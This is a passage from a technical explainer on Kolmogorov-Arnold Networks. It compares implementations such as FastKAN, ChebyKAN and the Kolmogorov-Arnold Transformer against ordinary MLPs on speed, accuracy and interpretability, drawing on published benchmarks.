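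This normalization takes little compute, but it makes the curves harder to interpret. The inputs (1, 2, 3) and (10, 20, 30) become identical, and each normalized value depends on all the inputs to the layer. A curve in FastKAN is therefore a function of one normalized number rather than one original variable, which is a drawback for someone trying to recover a physical formula.

Li reports that FastKAN's forward pass, which calculates the outputs, is 3.33 times as fast as efficient-KAN's, taking 223 microseconds instead of 742. The test used a single layer with 100 inputs and 100 outputs on an NVIDIA V100 graphics processor, with eight basis functions per curve in both packages. Li averaged ten rounds of 1,000 repetitions, with grid updates and layer normalization turned off.

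Training also needs a backward pass, which computes how to change each parameter. With both passes, the times were 1,160 and 925 microseconds, so FastKAN was only 1.25 times as fast. The project page advertises the larger, forward-only speedup, but the 1.25 figure is a better guide to training speed. Even that may somewhat overstate FastKAN's advantage, because FastKAN normally also performs layer normalization, which the test left out.

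The change did not reduce accuracy when Li used both packages to train networks of shape [784, 64, 10] on MNIST for 20 epochs (passes through the training data). Li says MNIST is not the best test for KANs and served only to check that the two packages were equivalent.

ReLU-KAN also avoids the recursion, by building its bumps from ReLU, the function that returns its input if positive and zero otherwise. *A Practitioner's Guide to Kolmogorov–Arnold Networks* (Noorizadegan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that it trains 5 to 20 times as fast as spline versions. However, each bump's second derivative jumps at the edges, which can cause trouble when the network has to solve a differential equation.

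### ChebyKAN

ChebyKAN, by the GitHub user SynodicMonth, does without a grid. Each edge function is a weighted sum of Chebyshev polynomials $T_n$:

$$\phi(x) = \sum_{n=0}^{N} c_n\,T_n(\tanh x)$$

The polynomials start with $T_0(z)=1$ and $T_1(z)=z$, and each later one comes from the two before it:

$$T_n(z) = 2z\,T_{n-1}(z) - T_{n-2}(z)$$

This gives $T_2 = 2z^2-1$, $T_3 = 2z(2z^2-1)-z = 4z^3-3z$, and $T_4 = 8z^4-8z^2+1$. A program doesn't have to repeat the recursion each time. The jaxkan package writes the polynomials out in its code, and ChebyKAN's contributors replaced the recursion with the equivalent formula $T_n(z)=\cos(n\arccos z)$, which a graphics processor can apply to all the inputs at once.

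Chebyshev polynomials stay between −1 and 1 as long as their input does, and tanh squeezes any number into that range. But tanh is nearly flat for large inputs. Its slope at $x=3$ is about 0.01, so almost no training signal gets through. According to the project description in ecosyste.ms' *ChebyKAN*, the network is very hard to train without layer normalization between the layers.

Unlike a B-spline coefficient, a Chebyshev coefficient affects the whole curve. Raising $c_4$ by 0.1 lifts the curve by 0.1 at $z=-1$, 0 and 1 and lowers it by 0.1 near $z=\pm0.71$. Chebyshev polynomials suit smooth functions, which a few of them can approximate closely. *Chebyshev Polynomial-Based Kolmogorov-Arnold Networks* (2024) cites rapid convergence and numerical stability as reasons for using them. A sharp local feature is harder to fit because correcting it disturbs the rest of the curve.

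SynodicMonth called the ChebyKAN code "VERY COARSE" and not fully tested. The model needed a low learning rate (the size of each training step) of 0.0002 and was very sensitive to it. On MNIST it reached roughly 97% accuracy after about 20 epochs, which SynodicMonth considered worse than an MLP. The project description originally included the claim that ChebyKAN was much better than MLPs at fitting smooth functions, but SynodicMonth crossed this out after another user pointed out that the MLP in the comparison was too big and poorly trained. In the corrected test, a well-trained MLP could match ChebyKAN's accuracy but took longer to reach it.

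Stability becomes a bigger problem in deep networks. Feeding one polynomial into another multiplies their degrees, so without tanh, three layers of degree 4 would produce a polynomial of degree 64. Noorizadegan and colleagues explain that training must then suppress the high-degree terms a problem does not need, but the same parameters also affect the low-degree terms.

Rigas, Anagnostopoulos and colleagues (2025), in *Training Deep Physics-Informed Kolmogorov-Arnold Networks*, traced part of the trouble to the random coefficients with which training begins. The usual method draws them all from the same distribution, whatever the polynomial's degree. If each layer then enlarges or shrinks the signal a little, the effect compounds with depth. Their remedy gives the coefficients of each basis function $B_m$ their own variance:

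$$\sigma_m^2 = \frac{1}{D}\cdot\frac{2}{n_{in}\,\mathbb{E}[B_m(x)^2] + n_{out}\,\mathbb{E}[B_m'(x)^2]}$$

$D$ is the number of basis functions and $\mathbb{E}$ is an average over the inputs. The term with $B_m$ keeps the signal at a steady size as it moves forward through the network, and the term with its slope, $B_m'$, does the same for the gradients moving back. Steeper basis functions therefore start with smaller coefficients. The rule applies to any basis and extends Glorot initialization, a standard method for MLPs.

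Rigas and colleagues tested it by training Chebyshev KANs with 2 to 12 hidden layers to solve differential equations. On Burgers' equation, a simple model of fluid flow, networks with the usual starting values failed beyond four hidden layers, with errors about as large as the solution itself. With the new values, the errors were as low as 0.001 to 0.0001. On the Allen–Cahn equation, which describes how mixtures separate, the new values helped at every size, but the deepest networks still failed, and the best results came from networks with two or four hidden layers.

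Rigas and colleagues also changed the architecture. Their RGA KAN adds a shortcut around each block of layers and a trainable number that sets how much the block contributes. If that number starts at zero, the block passes its input on unchanged, and training can bring in the extra depth gradually. On nine equations, these networks consistently beat ordinary Chebyshev KANs with the same number of parameters, often by several orders of magnitude. *KANLab* (2026), an interactive tool for experimenting with KANs, offers several methods for choosing starting values and describes the subject as still in development.

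Instead of the polynomials, FourierKAN used sines and cosines, and Wav-KAN used stretched and shifted copies of a short wave.

### The KANLib comparison

In June 2026 Hoever and Schiele compared pykan, efficient-KAN and FastKAN with their own library, KANLib, under the same conditions. The task was to predict median house values from eight features in the California Housing dataset, which has 20,640 samples from the 1990 census. Each network had the shape [8, 30, 1] and ten grid intervals per curve. They trained on 80% of the samples for 300 epochs, repeated this 20 times with new starting values, and measured the root mean squared error (RMSE) on the remaining 20%. The times are for prediction on a desktop CPU, averaged over 1,000 inputs.

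| Implementation | Parameters | Prediction time (ms) | RMSE |
|---|---|---|---|
| pykan | 4,050 | 205.8 | 0.541 |
| efficient-KAN | 4,050 | 142.1 | 0.545 |
| FastKAN | 3,811 | 41.2 | 0.550 |
| KANLib, B-splines | 4,050 | 140.7 | 0.540 |
| KANLib, Gaussians | 4,050 | 45.2 | 0.548 |

Each of the 270 edge functions has 15 parameters: 13 spline coefficients and the weights $w_b$ and $w_s$. FastKAN omits $w_s$, which leaves 14 parameters per function, or 270 × 14 = 3,780 across all the edge functions. The remaining 31 parameters match one offset for each of the 30 middle nodes and one for the output node.

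FastKAN was five times as fast as pykan, and its error was less than 2% higher. It was 3.5 times as fast as efficient-KAN, close to the forward-pass speed-up that Li had measured on a GPU. efficient-KAN was about 1.4 times as fast as pykan. By then pykan had already adopted the single spline evaluation, so the comparison understates how slow it was in spring 2024.

For anyone who needs only predictions from a small network, these results favor Gaussians. They are less useful to other users because Hoever and Schiele did not measure training time or speed on a GPU. They also turned off grid updates and layer normalization, which these packages use to keep inputs in range, and they did not try to extract a formula, which is the purpose of pykan's slower design.

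A library can use fast basis functions and still support grid updates and grid extension. KANLib supports both features for Gaussians as well as B-splines, though its Gaussian grids must stay evenly spaced.

### How much do pykan's extras matter?

Hoever and Schiele also removed parts of the edge function, which made little difference on this dataset. Without the SiLU term, KANLib's B-spline network was about 6% faster and its error fell from 0.540 to 0.535. Without the spline weight $w_s$, the error rose to 0.550.

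In *Trying Kolmogorov-Arnold Networks in Practice*, programmer Casey Primozic describes building a KAN from scratch, reusing only pykan's B-spline code. It fitted simple one-variable curves well. But when Primozic trained networks to reproduce small images by predicting each pixel's brightness from its coordinates, they performed badly or failed to converge. Changing the number of layers, the grid and the learning rate helped only a little.

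pykan itself had worked well for Primozic, who went back to its source code and found much more than the basic equation. It had the SiLU term, the spline weights and an offset at each node. It also had grid updates, grid extension and L-BFGS, an optimizer that uses estimates of the loss function's curvature to choose its steps. Primozic added the SiLU term, the spline weights and the offsets, and made the layers smaller to keep the number of parameters the same. Results improved, but training became much slower.

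The best KAN reached a loss of about 0.0011, compared with 0.0006 for a plain MLP with tanh functions. Primozic did not try the grid features or L-BFGS, and acknowledges that the implementation may have missed something or that the task may not suit KANs. Still, variants that copy only the basic KAN equation may do worse than pykan for reasons unrelated to their choice of basis functions. Primozic also tried replacing each spline with $\tanh(ax^2+bx)$, which has two trainable numbers. This version came fairly close to the spline version on the images and trained about ten times as fast.

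## Do KANs for images and time series beat ordinary networks?

KANs do not beat ordinary networks in most image tests, and when they do, the margin is usually small. In an early example from the KAN paper, Liu and colleagues trained KANs and MLPs on the MNIST digits for 2,000 steps each. A KAN with 100 middle nodes and five intervals per curve classified 98.2% of the test images correctly after 436 seconds of training. An MLP of the same shape reached 97.9% in 8 seconds.

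That difference amounts to 30 of the 10,000 test images, and the KAN had about 794,000 parameters, compared with 79,500 for the MLP. With a second layer of 100 hidden nodes, the MLP was slightly more accurate, at 97.7% to the KAN's 97.6%. Liu and colleagues call the two comparable and suspect that MNIST is too simple to reveal a difference. They attribute the KAN's long training time to the spline recursion and the grid updates.

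KANs did much better at reproducing a single picture from pixel coordinates, a task on which Primozic's simpler KANs had lost to an MLP. Liu and colleagues measured the match in decibels (higher is closer). On a standard test photograph, a KAN scored 32.1, compared with 22.1 for an MLP with about as many parameters and 30.8 for SIREN, an MLP that uses sine waves for this purpose. With 100 intervals per curve in the first layer instead of ten, the KAN reached 45.8. It trained for 1,800 seconds, compared with 182 for the MLP and 407 for SIREN. However, memorizing one image in detail is quite different from recognizing new ones.

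### Convolutional KANs

A convolutional neural network (CNN), a standard design for images, slides a small table of weights called a kernel across the picture. At each position it multiplies the pixels under the kernel by the weights and adds up the products. A convolutional KAN has an edge function in each cell of the kernel instead of a weight. On an image with pixels $a$, the output at row $r$ and column $c$ is

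$$y_{r,c} = \sum_{u,v} \phi_{uv}(a_{r+u,\,c+v})$$

where $u$ and $v$ run over the kernel's rows and columns. One such kernel can, for example, ignore the center pixel unless it is bright while simply scaling its neighbors. An ordinary kernel can only scale pixels, and any nonlinear function comes after the sum.

The extra flexibility takes many more parameters. A 3×3 kernel with cubic splines and a grid size of ten has 135, while an ordinary 3×3 kernel has nine. *Convolutional Kolmogorov-Arnold Networks* (Bodner, Tepsich and colleagues, 2025, first released in June 2024) gives the count for a $K \times K$ kernel as $K^2(\text{gridsize}+2)$. That formula yields only 108 because it leaves out three additional coefficients for each cubic spline. The count of 135 matches the sizes of the networks tested in the paper.

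Bodner and colleagues hoped that more capable kernels would save parameters by reducing the need for large fully connected layers at the end of the network. They tuned and compared their networks on Fashion-MNIST, a collection of small pictures of clothing. The networks below all end in an ordinary MLP, and the KAN kernels have a grid size of ten.

| Network | Parameters | Test accuracy | Minutes per epoch |
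|---|---|---|---|
| Small, ordinary kernels | 1,540 | 87.10% | 0.23 |
| Small, KAN kernels | 5,310 | 87.43% | 1.17 |
| Medium, ordinary kernels | 3,020 | 88.34% | 0.21 |
| Medium, KAN kernels | 9,940 | 88.99% | 1.64 |
| Big, ordinary kernels | 26,620 | 89.44% | 0.21 |
| Big, KAN kernels | 33,540 | 89.15% | 1.65 |
| Medium, more ordinary convolutions | 6,930 | 89.56% | 0.21 |

The abstract claims competitive accuracy with up to 50% fewer parameters. Some comparisons support this. The medium network with KAN kernels has far fewer parameters than the big CNN and comes within half a point of its accuracy. But the CNN in the last row is even smaller, trains almost eight times as fast, and beats every KAN in the study. For this dataset, adding ordinary kernels was a better use of parameters than making each kernel more flexible.

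The curves did not make the networks easier to understand either. Bodner and colleagues found no recognizable pattern in them. They also turned off the sparsity penalty because their networks trained faster and performed better without it.

### The Kolmogorov-Arnold Transformer

Many larger image models are vision transformers, which cut a picture into patches, pass information between the patches with attention layers, and process each patch with a small MLP. Yang and Wang (2025), in *Kolmogorov–Arnold Transformer*, replaced the MLPs with KAN layers and trained the result on ImageNet, a set of about 1.3 million photographs in 1,000 classes.

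Standard KAN layers failed badly at this scale. The small model reached 62.9% accuracy, compared with 78.8% for the ordinary version, even though it had more than twice as many parameters. The largest model did not train at all. Yang and Wang therefore designed a cheaper layer. In place of a B-spline it uses a rational function, one polynomial divided by another:

$$F(x) = \frac{a_0 + a_1x + \dots + a_5x^5}{1 + |b_1x + \dots + b_4x^4|}$$

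The denominator is never below 1, so the function stays finite at every input. By the paper's count, evaluating it takes 21 arithmetic operations, compared with 204 for a cubic spline on three intervals.

Most of the savings come from sharing. Yang and Wang divide a layer's inputs into eight groups, and all the connections leaving a group use the same rational function. Each connection keeps only a weight of its own:

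$$y_j = \sum_i w_{ji}\,F_{g(i)}(x_i)$$

where $g(i)$ is the group of input $i$. A layer with 768 inputs and 3,072 outputs has about 2.4 million connections, and a standard KAN would learn a separate curve for each. The new layer learns eight curves with 38 coefficients in total, since the groups also share a numerator. It first applies the curves to the inputs and then multiplies by a table of weights, as an MLP does. Yang and Wang themselves call it "a specialized MLP".

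They also chose starting values that keep the signal at a steady size from layer to layer. The tiny model reached 74.6% with these values and 53.2% with random starting coefficients.

| Model size | ViT (ordinary) | DeiT (ordinary, better training) | Standard KAN layers | Kolmogorov-Arnold Transformer (KAT) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tiny | 72.7% | 72.2% | 64.9% | 74.6% |
| Small | 78.8% | 79.8% | 62.9% | 81.2% |
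| Base | 79.1% | 81.8% | failed | 82.3% |

Yang and Wang emphasize the gap of about three points between the base-size KAT and ViT. DeiT is the fairer comparison because KAT mainly follows DeiT's training recipe. KAT's lead over DeiT shrinks from 2.4 points for the tiny model to 0.5 for the base model. The new layer may not account for all of that lead, because KAT's attention layers also start from specially chosen values, a technique published two years after DeiT.

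Another of their experiments kept the ordinary MLP in the tiny ViT and changed only its activation, the nonlinear function at each node. A learned rational function raised accuracy from 72.7% to 73.6%. This achieved nearly half of KAT's gain over ViT at this size without using a KAN.

KAT trains much more slowly than an ordinary transformer, although it needs hardly any more arithmetic. In *FlashKAT*, Raffel and Chen (2026) found that the small KAT model took 123 times as long as ViT for a forward and backward pass. To test whether arithmetic caused the slowdown, they made the graphics processor repeat the calculations inside the rational function up to eight times, and the running time did not change.

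Memory access during the backward pass caused the problem, partly because the coefficients were shared. In Raffel and Chen's test, about 155 million input values each contributed to the gradients of ten coefficients, but there were only 80 coefficients. The original code added each contribution separately to that coefficient's total in the processor's main memory. Only one thread can update a total at a time, so the others had to wait.

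FlashKAT first adds up the contributions within each block of threads, then sends one subtotal per block to main memory. This made the rational function's backward pass 140 times as fast. Training as a whole became 72 to 86.5 times as fast, depending on model size, and accuracy stayed within 0.2 points of the original. FlashKAT still processes 27% to 30% fewer images per second than ViT during training, and its accuracy gain over DeiT at the base size is now 0.4 points.

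### Time series

A KAN can forecast a time series without any change to its layers. *Scientific Machine Learning with Kolmogorov-Arnold Networks* (2025) describes one early use, forecasting traffic on a communications satellite. The network takes the past week's 168 hourly measurements as separate inputs. A separate edge function connects each input to each node in the next layer, and each node adds up the values it receives. The 24 outputs are forecasts for each hour of the next day. The design doesn't encode the order of the measurements, so the network has to learn any pattern in time from the data.

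Using past values as inputs can cause a problem related to spectral bias, because neighboring values are often nearly equal. Spectral bias is the tendency of neural networks to learn slow variation first and rapid oscillation much later, if at all. Wang, Siegel and colleagues (2025) argue in *On the Expressiveness and Spectral Bias of KANs* that KANs suffer from it less than MLPs. They analyzed a KAN with a single layer and no SiLU term. How fast gradient descent learns a pattern depends on how steeply the loss curves in the corresponding direction. They found that, apart from a few redundant directions, the ratio of the steepest curvature to the shallowest, called the condition number, is at most a constant times the number of inputs, however fine the grid.

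This analysis assumes that the inputs vary independently. Zeng, Wang and Wang (2026), in *Autocorrelation Reintroduces Spectral Bias in KANs for Time Series Forecasting*, repeated it for a window of $p$ past values whose correlations form a table $R$. Their bounds on the condition number $\kappa$ are

$$\frac{\lambda_{\max}(R)}{2\,\lambda_{\min}(R)} \;\le\; \kappa \;\le\; \frac{p\,C_k}{\lambda_{\min}(R)}$$

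where $\lambda_{\max}$ and $\lambda_{\min}$ are the largest and smallest eigenvalues of $R$, and $C_k$ depends on the splines.

With a window of two values, the eigenvalues are $1+\rho$ and $1-\rho$, where $\rho$ is the correlation. The larger corresponds to the average of the two values and the smaller to their difference. At a correlation of 0.8, the eigenvalues are 1.8 and 0.2, so $\kappa$ is at least 4.5. At a correlation of 0.98, $\kappa$ is at least 49.5. If consecutive values hardly differ, the network gets little signal from their difference, which contains the rapid variation. The derivation is approximate because it assumes that the spline values are as strongly correlated as the inputs.

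As a remedy, Zeng and colleagues apply the discrete cosine transform (DCT) to the window before it enters the network. The DCT rewrites the window as a sum of cosine waves. The first number it produces reflects the window's average, and later ones reflect increasingly fast variation. These numbers are much less correlated than the original values. Zeng and colleagues then rescale each number to the same spread, so rapid variation is no longer a faint signal.

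They tested this with FastKAN on artificial series of 5,000 values, using windows of 3, 6 and 15 past values and 100 runs at each of eight correlation strengths. The target was the sum of one slow sine wave, two faster ones and a little noise. The plain KAN's error grew steadily with the correlation, mainly because the network failed to learn the faster waves. With the longest window, it missed them almost entirely. With the DCT, the error hardly depended on the correlation, and for the shortest window it fell to about a tenth of the plain KAN's.

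However, the test was unusually favorable to the remedy. Zeng and colleagues built the target from two combinations of past values, one with the repeating weights 1, 1, 1 and the other with 1, −2, 1. For all three window lengths, these happen to be two of the DCT's waves. The transform therefore gave the network the exact two variables it needed, each as a single input, and KANs are best at learning curves of single inputs. The reduced correlation may explain only part of the improvement. The experiment also included no MLP and no real data, so it doesn't show whether KANs forecast better than ordinary networks.

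### Matching the budgets

Many early comparisons gave KANs and ordinary networks different numbers of parameters or different amounts of computation. To correct this, Yu, Yu and Wang (2024), in *KAN or MLP*, trained both kinds of network in many sizes on 28 datasets and compared the best results at equal parameter counts, then at equal computation. On the datasets generated from formulas, the networks only had to predict values, not recover the expressions.

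| Task | Datasets | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Images | 8 | MLP better on all 8 |
| General machine learning | 8 | MLP better on 6, KAN on 1, and 1 about equal |
| Audio | 2 | MLP better on both |
| Text | 2 | MLP better on 1, no consistent winner on the other |
| Formulas, equal parameters | 8 | KAN better on 7 |
| Formulas, equal computation | 8 | KAN better on 2, MLP on 1, the rest about equal |

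The equal-computation results are somewhat unfair to KANs because Yu and colleagues counted operations as in pykan's original code, including the repeated spline evaluations that efficient-KAN had removed. But the KANs also lost on every image dataset when the networks had equal numbers of parameters, a comparison that doesn't depend on how operations are counted.

Yu and colleagues then gave MLPs learned B-splines as activations. These MLPs matched or beat KANs on the formulas in every case, and caught up with them on two general datasets where ordinary MLPs had trailed. It made little difference whether the splines came before or after the weights, or whether there was one per connection or only one per input or output. The splines did little to improve results on images. KANs' advantage on formulas therefore seems to come mostly from having learned curves, rather than from putting them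 on the connections.

Yu and colleagues also retested the KAN paper's claim that KANs can learn new tasks without forgetting old ones. Liu and colleagues had shown this with a series of one-dimensional peaks. Yu and colleagues trained networks on the MNIST digits 0 to 2, then 3 to 5, then 6 to 9. Afterwards, every KAN scored 0% on the first two groups, while an MLP with about 400,000 parameters still scored 74% and 65%. A spline's local bumps preserve earlier learning when each task has its own range of inputs, but images of different digits use the same range of pixel values.

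Later comparisons have had mixed results. In *Is the Statistical Advantage Worth the Cost?* (2026), KANs had higher test accuracy on nine of 12 classification datasets. In *Kolmogorov Arnold networks (KAN) for aerodynamic prediction* (2026), MLPs were slightly but consistently better, although the best KAN was much smaller than the best MLP and trained significantly faster.

*Neural variational Skyrmions as a topological benchmark* (2026) shows that a KAN can do better or worse than an MLP on the same task, depending on how they are compared. The networks were trained to find the lowest-energy form of a skyrmion, a particle-like twist in a field. A KAN found an energy 0.0009 lower than an MLP with tanh activations and default settings. Against an MLP with the more modern GELU activation and a well-chosen learning rate, the difference was less than 0.0001. Which network did better in that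 comparison depended on whether both trained for the same number of epochs or the same number of seconds. A published win for KANs may therefore reflect a poorly tuned MLP, and a reported speed gap may be due more to the code than to the architecture. Still, KANs used their parameters more efficiently on this task between about 400 and 10,000 parameters, and the paper recommends them as the safer default there.

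### Are they the same network?

A common objection to comparing KANs with MLPs is that each can be rewritten as the other. Liu and colleagues accept this criticism as reasonable. Wang and colleagues, including Liu, worked out how each conversion affects the size of the network.

An MLP whose activation is ReLU, or a power of it, can be rewritten as a KAN of the same width and at most twice the depth, with only two grid intervals per curve. Wang and colleagues' conversion from a KAN to an MLP produces a much wider network. A spline is a sum of pieces that each switch on at one grid point, and the MLP uses a node for each piece. A KAN of width $W$ with $G$ intervals and splines of order $k$, and without the SiLU term, becomes an MLP of width $(G+2k+1)W^2$ and at most twice the depth. For example, a KAN five nodes wide with ten intervals and cubic splines becomes an MLP 425 nodes wide. Wang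 and colleagues do not know whether a smaller MLP is possible for deep networks.

Liu had replied to the objection in a May 2024 blog post, *Philosophical thoughts on Kolmogorov-Arnold Networks*. Liu wrote that calling KANs and MLPs the same because they can express the same functions is like calling a person and a cup the same because both consist of atoms. Liu argued that the two may still differ in how well they train and handle new data, and in how easily people can interpret them. Liu expected KANs to suit science, where people explain things by breaking them into simple parts, but also expected them to be bad at some tasks, noting that MLPs had proved effective in vision and language. The post ends by suggesting that experiments would probably settle more than philosophy.

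As the reply says, equal expressive power does not mean equal performance. Standard KAN layers failed on ImageNet in a model where MLPs of a third to half the size worked well, and no one could have predicted that from the conversion theorems. But the experiments support a weaker form of the objection. KAT succeeded with a design closer to an MLP, and MLPs with splines matched KANs on formulas. For prediction, the useful distinction seems to be between fixed and learned curves, and both KANs and MLPs can have learned ones.

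Interpretability, the difference that mattered most to Liu, is harder to judge from these tests. They measured accuracy, error and speed, and a network can do well on all three even if no one can read a formula from it. To test Liu's claim, researchers would have to give users a trained KAN and an equally accurate MLP with spline activations, and compare how often the users recover the right formula from each.
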